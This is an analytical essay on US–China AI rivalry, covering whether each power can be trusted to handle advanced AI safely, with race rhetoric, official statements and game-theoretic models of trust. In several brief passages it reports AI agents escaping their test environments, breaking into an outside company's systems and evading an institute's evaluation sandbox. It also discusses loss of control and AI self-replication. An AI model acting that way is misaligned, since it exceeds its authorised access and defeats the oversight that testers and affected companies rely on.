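# Can rival great powers be assumed to handle advanced AI safely?

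## The question, the rivals and the basic ideas

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each government must decide how cautious to be while the other keeps building, partly based on a guess about how its rival will behave. Slowing down may only give away a lead if the rival will cut corners regardless, but racing may create a hazard both would rather avoid if the rival would take care once it saw the danger. People arguing about the AI race (competition in which each side values being ahead and so has reason to sacrifice caution for speed) often assume one of these guesses is right.

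American and Chinese officials raise different concerns about AI, although in the popular version of their disagreement each side says that a pause would hand the future to a reckless rival. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In March of that year a spokesman for China's defence ministry, Jiang Bin, was asked about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He warned of "technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026) and of a future like the one in *The Terminator* (Dawn, *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*). Johnson did not call China reckless, and his worry would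 stand even if China were perfectly careful. Jiang did accuse the United States of recklessness, but he was talking about weapons and said nothing about a pause or about who is ahead.

### How the rivals stand in December 2026

American companies lead with closed models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") they keep private. Chinese companies compete mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and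 its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is probably the low end. Raschka's method covers only released models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months and ranks a model from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs) take effect.

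The difference in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling computing power less than doubles the pace of research. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier, the small group of most capable models at any given time, against a changing set of dozens in China. The American government would therefore have far fewer firms to watch than the Chinese government if it wanted to restrain its own industry.

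Russia has no leading AI developer. It matters here because of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades guessing how the other would handle nuclear weapons. Archives have since shown that some of those guesses were wrong.

### What "responsible" would have to mean

"China will handle AI responsibly" sounds like one claim, and so does the same sentence about the United States. Each contains five claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

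1. The state sees the risk.
2. It wants to reduce the risk.
3. It is able to reduce it.
4. It would still do so when behind.
5. It keeps its promises to other states.

"The state" is shorthand for the officials who decide, and they may disagree with one another and with the companies that build the models.

Evidence that Beijing sees the risk is fairly easy to find. In an official safety framework of September 2024, it said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and in a 2025 version it added a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that Beijing has warned of a "self-accelerating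 trend" in AI. In the United States, the loudest warnings come from industry. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) recounts, while President Trump said the critics' scenarios would not happen. It would be a mistake to treat the companies' alarm as the American government's, or a Chinese framework as a description of what Chinese companies do.

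A government can see a danger and still care more about growth or military strength, so a useful measure of how much it wants to reduce the risk is what it will give up to do so. When Johnson ruled out a moratorium, he also said that AI needs independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He wants more safety, but not if it means giving up the lead. China's May 2026 rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) instruct developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The rules place a burden on companies, though the text alone doesn't show how strictly they are enforced.

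People most often forget the claim about ability, perhaps because it has little to do with character. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he writes that even the leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 support his view, and either could have happened under a government with the best intentions. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

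The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently second. This reluctance is not peculiar to China. Parrack's case that the United States has room to slow its research rests on the country's nine-to-one advantage in computing power, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from a rival with less of it, or from the United States if that advantage shrank.

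Whether a government will keep its promises is another separate question. The US and China agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI after Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan expects such talks to show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, because officials who have done so can discuss it in detail. He does not expect the talks to show whether that side will act or keep a pledge, and he thinks trust between the two powers is unrealistic for now.

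### An accident, or an enemy's success

People who call a rival's AI "unsafe" may fear either of two things. One is an accident, at worst a loss of control over the system, that harms everyone regardless of who built it. The other is that the system works as intended and its owners use it to dominate others. At the extreme, they fear the rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

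Officials combine the two. Jiang warned of runaway technology and, in the same answer, objected to the use of AI in pursuit of "absolute military hegemony" (the Chinese text is in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). On the American side, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise used his September essay to ask for a slower pace on safety grounds and for continued limits on China's purchases of advanced chips, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

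The difference matters because the same fact about a rival can reduce one fear and increase the other. Suppose Chinese engineers found a reliable way to keep very capable AI under human control. An American who feared an accident would be relieved, but one who feared domination would worry more, since an army can use a weapon it trusts.

Views on policy also depend on whether people worry more about accidents or domination. Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. That is sound advice about accidents, but someone preoccupied with domination will focus on the 2 per cent gain in an adversary's capability.

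Mixing the fears also makes diplomacy harder. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports Chinese experts' view that both camps in the American debate, Amodei's and Johnson's, are trying to contain China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that reading, but a proposal that joins a safety measure to chip restrictions makes it easy to read the debate that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the same newspaper, argues that the danger is shared because the winner of the race would not escape the safety risks. A country that is behind has reason to publicise this argument, but the argument could still be right.

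### The security dilemma and three habits of judgement

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to use AI tools to search Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who described the plan as a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that American attacks on Chinese infrastructure had come first and that China would protect itself "with all measures necessary". The exchange, recorded in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), rests on an anonymous remark, but it is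 typical of a security dilemma in that each side describes its own step as a response to the other's.

Not every rivalry is of this kind. The political scientist Charles Glaser separates greedy states, which want more than they have, from insecure ones, which are afraid of losing what they have. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he sets out the standard advice for a greedy rival, which is to deter it with military strength and shows of resolve. With an insecure rival, policymakers have to consider the security dilemma, because the same strength may frighten it into arming. But greedy and insecure states can look much alike from outside.

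The asymmetric assumption is the expectation that one's own side will be careful and the rival reckless, made without applying the same test to both. A commentator in Washington would be making it if they attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a fault that OpenAI's engineers will fix, but Kimi K3's evasion of the British test to the way China does things. The American incident was arguably worse, since it reached an outside company. A Chinese commentator could make the same error in reverse. The error is failing to check, so the assumption can still turn out to be correct, and one country may well be more careful than the other. Someone who has compared their records and found a difference has not made this error.

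The worst-case assumption means planning as if the rival were certainly hostile or reckless, however likely the planner believes that to be. A planner in Beijing might put the chance of an AI-enabled attack on the power grid at one in twenty. If the attack would cost fifty times as much as full protection against it, the expected loss from doing nothing is two and a half times the cost of protection (0.05 × 50 = 2.5), so preparing for the worst is sensible. But this calculation assumes that the preparations don't change the chance of an attack. If they include weapons that alarm Washington, they may make one more likely. Secrecy also encourages worst-case planning. Sheehan writes that without information about the other side's testing and safeguards, leaders in both countries will "understandably assume the worst".

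Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks and acts as one's own side would. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts an American debate about whether AI could threaten humanity with a Chinese leadership that largely sees AI as powerful but governable. An American who expects Beijing to slow down for the same reasons that worry a researcher in San Francisco is mirror-imaging, and may be wrong. Mirror-imaging can produce distrust as easily as trust, because an official who would cheat on an agreement will tend to suppose that the other side is already cheating.

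### Two games

Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, show when a state's belief about its rival matters. In both games, two states each choose between restraint and racing, and both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Learning that the rival is trustworthy does not help, because a side that is sure its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

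The assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, differs in that each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. A side races only to avoid being left behind. Two states that both want to be careful can still race because each doubts the other, but in this game better information about the rival could change the result.

Whether the United States and China are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on whether they fear disaster or a rival's victory more. If a reckless race would probably end in disaster even for the winner, winning alone is worth little and the situation resembles the assurance game. If the winner could expect to control its systems and dictate terms, the situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The two governments may disagree about which game they are in. The rewards can also change. Salib wants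 Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage China into a mutual deal. If such a threat works, it does so by making the race less attractive than restraint.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Official statements are the most direct evidence that a government sees a risk, and detailed statements are stronger evidence than expressions of concern. They are weak evidence of what the government will do, because it can easily say one thing and do another. Formal models show what follows if states have certain aims and beliefs. They can expose a bad inference, such as the idea that two careful states will never race, but they can't show which aims Beijing or Washington has. Laboratory experiments and war games record what people choose when placed in such situations, but the participants have usually never run a country. Surveys measure what citizens or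 experts believe about the other side, which helps to explain the pressure on leaders but doesn't show whether those beliefs are right.

History has an advantage over all of these because, for some nuclear and biological programmes, researchers can now compare what a state believed about its rival with what the rival was doing. But there are few such cases, and software is easier to copy and hide than a missile.

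A state's present conduct, meaning its rules, enforcement, testing and handling of accidents, is the most direct evidence of whether it wants to reduce the risk and is able to. But the United States is currently ahead in AI and China is behind, so their present conduct gives little evidence of how either would act if their positions were reversed.

Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that another party is doing what it promised. It could make guesses about that party's character less important. Its main difficulty is that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that the inspected state needs for its security.

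## What American and Chinese leaders say about each other's AI

American officials mostly describe Chinese AI as a competitor to beat, and Chinese officials mostly describe American AI policy as an attempt to hold China back. Officials in both countries rarely discuss how carefully the other's engineers work. Their speeches are good evidence of what they assume about the rival, or at least of what they think an audience will accept, but poor evidence of how the rival behaves.

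### American officials on winning

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". It opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, in which the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), shows that politicians of both parties talk this way. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, warned that a country behind in AI would "fall behind everywhere". Vice President Vance said that if America paused to work on safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

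President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" on 13 September 2026 while playing down calls for a slowdown, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The slogan doesn't specify what the winner would gain or how long they would keep it.

These politicians fear Chinese power much more than accidents with Chinese AI. Some, including Cruz, were also arguing against regulation at home, and a technology trade group cited the race with China to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It is hard to tell how much of this talk reflects a belief about China and how much a dislike of regulation.

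Calls for the United States to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental tasks, predate Trump's second term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." Brakel (2024) replied in *Panda vs. Eagle* that Aschenbrenner had also called the control of much smarter systems an unsolved problem and said that failure could be catastrophic. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

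### Amodei's three essays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the most detailed American case for distrusting China, but he also wants to cooperate with it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He warned that an AI could seize power, an autocratic state could use AI for repression, or individuals could use it to make biological weapons.

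In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He would let other countries join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and he hopes the whole world eventually will. China could join in theory, but only by giving up practices its government considers necessary to its rule.

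By September, Amodei was asking companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI may hand it to "authoritarian powers", while building it too fast is "reckless". He said that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales, and accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

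The two requests are compatible, because a country that wants to slow down without losing its lead has an interest in slowing its rival too. But the rival then has to cooperate with a government that is working to weaken it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, interviewed by Castillo and Chan, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's computing power. Cold War history partly answers her question. Western governments limited technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the decades in which the superpowers negotiated arms control, but Washington did not ask Moscow in those talks to accept permanent inferiority in the weapons under discussion.

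### How Beijing answered

Two days after Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", Xinhua reported. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

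Stan points out that the ministry treated a personal essay by Amodei, a chief executive, as White House policy. Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before, so Beijing was wrong about that half of Amodei's programme. But the other half, restricting chip sales to China, is American policy.

The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A longer Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed Amodei's position to money. Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models and would gain from restrictions on them. But a commercial motive doesn't make an argument false, and a general slowdown would also cost Anthropic sales.

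The charge of monopoly came up in a separate dispute the same month. American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, but it also defended distillation by saying that many AI companies use it. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

China officially presents itself as a responsible power that shares its technology. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (Global Times, 2026) borrows a comparison from *The New York Times*, in which Americans treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons, which a state must guard, while China treats it like nuclear energy, which countries can share and sell. The article accepts that AI carries risks but says the "truly responsible" way to manage them is through openness and common rules, and it offers China's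 open-weight models as proof of good faith.

The comparison with nuclear energy doesn't fit very well. Countries share nuclear energy under tight controls, and inspectors count the fuel, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The editors argue against American restrictions on the grounds that people can copy and retrain AI models at relatively low cost, but this is also a reason to worry about releasing the most capable models.

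### Disagreement inside China

Scholars at Chinese universities can be more even-handed than the newspapers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, but her essay for an academic centre, *Beyond the AI Race*, blames neither country. She argues that talk of a race makes speed the priority and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. She is particularly worried that if an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's networks, that country may mistake the failure for an attack and have little time to check. She proposes small steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

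Other influential people in China have resisted restraint. According to Brakel, *The Economist* identified two of them in 2024: Zhu Songchun, the director of a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister. On the other side were Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who led the state's expert committee on AI governance. Both had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao that June to praise his work, and Brakel concluded that the safety-minded camp seemed to be winning "for now".

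A letter of praise is weak evidence of policy, and Brakel was writing more than two years ago. But the names are enough to show that China has no single view, whether reckless or careful. Comparing the two countries is also difficult because American politicians argue in public, while the Chinese state influences which opinions appear in print. An outsider may therefore underestimate how many Chinese officials want to go faster.

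### "We must be first", step by step

The American case for racing usually has five steps, though few people state all of them:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI.
2. If the rival builds it first, the rival will be careless with it or abuse it.
3. We would be careful.
4. So we must be first.
5. So we must hurry.

Chinese officials make a similar argument but reach a different conclusion. They say that AI will spread anyway, and that America would monopolise it while China would share it, so nobody should hold China back. They do not usually say in public that China must be first. Both countries' arguments assume that their own side would handle AI better than the other, and both need evidence for that assumption.

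**Someone will build it.** Even some critics of the race accept this step, including Bauschard (2026), who agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But how soon someone builds it depends partly on whoever is ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach would succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this case to argue that racing ahead can speed up a rival's progress.

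Carelessness with AI and abuse of it are separate accusations against a rival, and the evidence for them differs. The best argument for expecting less of Beijing is that China censors its press and punishes people who embarrass officials, and a state can't correct mistakes it doesn't hear about. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A Chinese laboratory could hide an AI accident in the same way, and no court or newspaper independent of the Communist Party could force it to disclose the accident. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company published a technical report, and METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation.

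The case also rests on aggression, since Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Chinese government already uses technology to monitor its citizens and could use better AI to make its rule permanent, which is one of Amodei's main fears. The distillation dispute adds a little to the case. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models, which is evidence of how those companies treat a competitor's rules but little evidence of whether they test their own models properly.

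A Chinese official could make a similar case against Washington. One of Trump's first acts on returning to office was to rescind an order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into various military systems, and said the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.) American export controls deny China the chips it would need to catch up, which to Beijing looks like preparation for dominance.

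Hegseth's remark is unusually direct evidence because he explicitly ranked speed above safety. Chinese officials rarely say anything so blunt in public, but China controls speech, so they are less likely to be caught saying it. The American case against China is strongest on concealment and repression, while the Chinese case against the United States is strongest on declared priorities. Neither case shows that one country's engineers are more careless than the other's.

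**We would be careful.** "We" can mean a company, a government or a group of democracies, and a speaker who trusts one of them may be vouching for all three. Amodei is more careful about this than most. In his June essay, he worries that an American government could use automated weapons to entrench its power, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely hold AI without checks. His confidence in democracies depends on their courts and elections, and he thinks even those need new laws to cope with AI. This is a better argument than trust in national character, but it makes the third step conditional on reforms that haven't happened yet.

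A lead in AI is worth a great deal only if it lasts or the leader can use it decisively before losing it. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Amodei assumes a three-year gap in his image of Marines and swordsmen, but Raschka's comparison of released models put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind. Arbel and Tokson add that competition in military AI has no end point, and that the leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival, or by threatening to.

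One serious reply to this is that some leads last. Arbel and Tokson concede this for stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, and America's advantage in computing power may last too. The other serious reply is that an AI able to improve itself could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and electricity to limit such growth. If they are wrong, being first could matter as much as Trump says.

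**So we must hurry.** This does not follow from the previous step, because a country can protect a lead in other ways. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) relies on America's advantage in computing power to protect its lead, and considers what could go wrong: China might pool its computing power when American companies couldn't, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it. Amodei also accepts that democracies should lead but rejects the conclusion that they should hurry. He would rather slow China down, so Beijing objects to him as much as to the politicians who want to race.

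### Whether hurrying undermines care

The fifth step can undermine the third. If "we" should be first because we are careful, then haste that makes us less careful weakens that argument.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what a person fears. Suppose that whoever first builds a very powerful AI may lose control of it. If neither country hurries, each is equally likely to be first, and the risk of losing control is 5 per cent if the United States is first and 20 per cent if China is. Hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the American risk and 5 to the Chinese risk. If only one country hurries, its chance of being first rises to 70 per cent.

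| | Chance that the US is first | Chance that the first builder loses control | Chance of loss of control or of China being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | 50% | 12.5% | 52.5% |
| Only the US hurries | 70% | 16.5% | 40.5% |
| Only China hurries | 30% | 19% | 71.5% |
| Both hurry | 50% | 20% | 57.5% |

In this example, an American who fears only loss of control should not hurry, whatever China does, even though the United States is always the safer of the two. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be just as bad should hurry in either case. But if China also hurries, that person ends up worse off than if neither country had (57.5 per cent against 52.5), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. These answers depend on the numbers chosen. If hurrying barely reduced safety, for instance, even someone who fears only loss of control should hurry.

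People who favour racing therefore need to show that haste adds little risk, or that the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner and Vance rely on the second claim. Hegseth accepts that haste adds risk but considers the risk worth taking. None of the three can consistently also claim that America deserves to be first because it is more careful.

### Is the race mostly a story?

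Several scholars think talk of a race does more harm than the competition it describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, titled his 2025 paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. In their account, talk of a race sets off a security dilemma in which each side takes the other's spending as proof that the race is real. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Amodei leaves out the security dilemma, so his hostility to China may help create the danger he wants to avoid.

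Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, is more interested in how the story is used. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, and notes that companies benefit from this belief because they prefer fewer rules. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that the sacrifice is unnecessary because well-designed rules often help innovation. This part of his case is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. We may learn little about the effects of delaying an AI model's release from a rule that made a car company build a better engine.

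The critics also disagree about how much a lead in AI would be worth. Arbel and Tokson think the benefits would be modest and temporary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take seriously the possibility that AI far more capable than humans could give its owner decisive power. They still oppose racing, because the United States might lose, because the fear of losing might start a war, and because both countries might lose control of what they build. Their argument is harder for supporters of racing to dismiss because it accepts their premise that the stakes are high.

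Many American speeches assume that China is racing to superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it "does not yet appear bent on" doing so. In that respect, the race began as a story. Still, the two countries do compete in chips, models and military systems, and the story has real effects because both governments act on it. An American official who stopped believing in the race would still face a China that has spent years preparing for American pressure.

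## Models of trust: when a careful state should expect care from its rival

How much a government needs to trust its rival before holding back depends on what it would lose if it were wrong. Game theorists work this out by giving each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a state values it. The payoffs here come from political scientist Andrew Kydd's game for studying the security dilemma, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) present it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

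Kydd imagines benign states, which would rather match a rival's restraint than exploit it, and hostile states, which would rather exploit it. Two benign states are in an assurance game. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two hostile states are in a prisoner's dilemma:

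| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A benign state knows its own type but not the other side's, so it can't be sure that its rival would return its restraint.

### How much trust is enough

In Kydd's model, trust is the probability *t* that the rival is benign and so willing to return restraint. A benign state that holds back gets a payoff of 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, an average of 3*t* − 1. If it races, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, an average of *t*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 3*t* − 1 ≥ *t*, or when trust is at least 1/2.

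Now suppose being exploited is worth −4 instead of −1. Holding back is then worth 6*t* − 4 on average, and the threshold rises to 4/5. The rival is no less trustworthy than before, but trusting it wrongly would do more harm. Two governments could therefore agree that a rival has a two-in-three chance of being benign and still rightly make opposite choices.

A more destructive race has the opposite effect. If the payoff is again −1 for being exploited but −3 for a mutual race, racing is worth 4*t* − 3, which at any level of trust is less than the 3*t* − 1 from holding back. Even a state certain that its rival will race does better to hold back, since −1 is better than −3.

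In any assurance game, the threshold is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and *b* is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. In Kydd's original numbers, both are 1.

The calculation also depends on a benign rival holding back. The rival may not, because it faces the same calculation and may distrust the careful state. A careful state therefore needs some idea of what its rival believes about it.

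### Starting from distrust

A state whose trust is below the threshold can first try restraint where less is at stake. In the longer version of Kydd's game, the two states choose twice. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, scaled down, and each state sees what the other did before choosing again. Suppose trust is only 1 in 5, below the 1/2 that a single round requires. The table shows each type's expected payoff over both rounds if both states take restraint in the first round as proof that a state is benign and racing as proof that it is hostile.

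| Stakes in first round (second round = 1) | Benign state holds back | Benign state races | Hostile state holds back at first | Hostile state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When the first round hardly matters, even a hostile state holds back, because it gives up little and can then exploit a trusting rival when the stakes are higher. When the first round matters as much as the second, even a benign state races, because the risk of holding back is too great. When the first round matters half as much as the second, benign states hold back and hostile ones race, so each side learns whether its rival is benign or hostile. Restraint is then a costly signal, meaning that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating it.

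Kydd showed that a suitable middle range of concession sizes exists however deep the distrust, but the range narrows as trust falls. With these payoffs, it runs from 40 to 67 per cent of the second round's stakes when trust is 1 in 5, and only from 20 to 25 per cent when trust is 1 in 10. Governments can't measure a concession that precisely. When Yoder and Haynes tested the game on people in a laboratory, low initial trust also did more damage than Kydd's theory predicts.

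The model also gives reason for caution about the small steps that diplomats favour, such as the safety-testing exchanges Xiao proposes. These may be worth having for the information, but a hostile state would probably agree to them too, so agreement is weak evidence that a rival can be trusted.

Offensive realists reject this optimism. They argue that no authority protects states from one another and that intentions are unknowable, so a state must assume the worst. They expect signals of goodwill to fail because any signal that is hard to fake is too dangerous to send. Kydd's middle range is a direct reply to that argument. Yoder and Haynes go further and call offensive realism "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states, since a rational state would not ignore evidence about its rival. They accept that it may describe how real leaders behave.

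The realists could make a better argument from the payoffs. If being exploited has a payoff of −100, the trust threshold in Kydd's single-round game is about 99 per cent, so planning for the worst is nearly right even if intentions are fairly easy to read. But this argument holds only if a mutual race is tolerable. If a mutual race has a payoff of −99, the threshold falls back to 50 per cent.

### The payoff in dispute

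Writers who apply these games to AI mostly disagree about the payoff to a state that races while its rival holds back. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that payoff is better than mutual restraint, and an assurance game if it is worse. A state that races alone will probably win, but it may lose control of what it builds.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, leave loss of control out of this payoff. In their formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down for safety while its rival continues always loses security, so both race. Catalini and colleagues think misaligned AI is dangerous, but they expect governments to care more about defeat because it is the more immediate threat. Hegseth's ranking of speed above alignment suggests that some officials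 do.

However, the formula alone doesn't quite produce a prisoner's dilemma. If two equal states slow down together, both lose security unless each gives more weight to its rival's strength than to its own. Explaining why a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint usually requires including the risk of accidents, which the formula leaves out.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, includes those accidents in the payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A state that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control, but with probability *q* it loses control and suffers a disaster of size *D*. Its average payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below 0 when *q* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game when the risk passes 10 per cent. The essay notes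 that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

The result depends heavily on how someone weighs the disaster against the prize. One reader of the essay replied that winning could mean control of vast resources for a very long time, which might be as good as extinction is bad. On that view the crossover is a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and few people in government are likely to think the risk is that high.

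The essay also points out, correctly, that the crossover does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, but the fear of losing still affects how much trust a state needs. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 per cent and the disaster is again nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once its trust reaches 44 per cent. If it thinks losing would be as bad as the disaster itself, as some of the American speeches imply, it needs 80 per cent trust.

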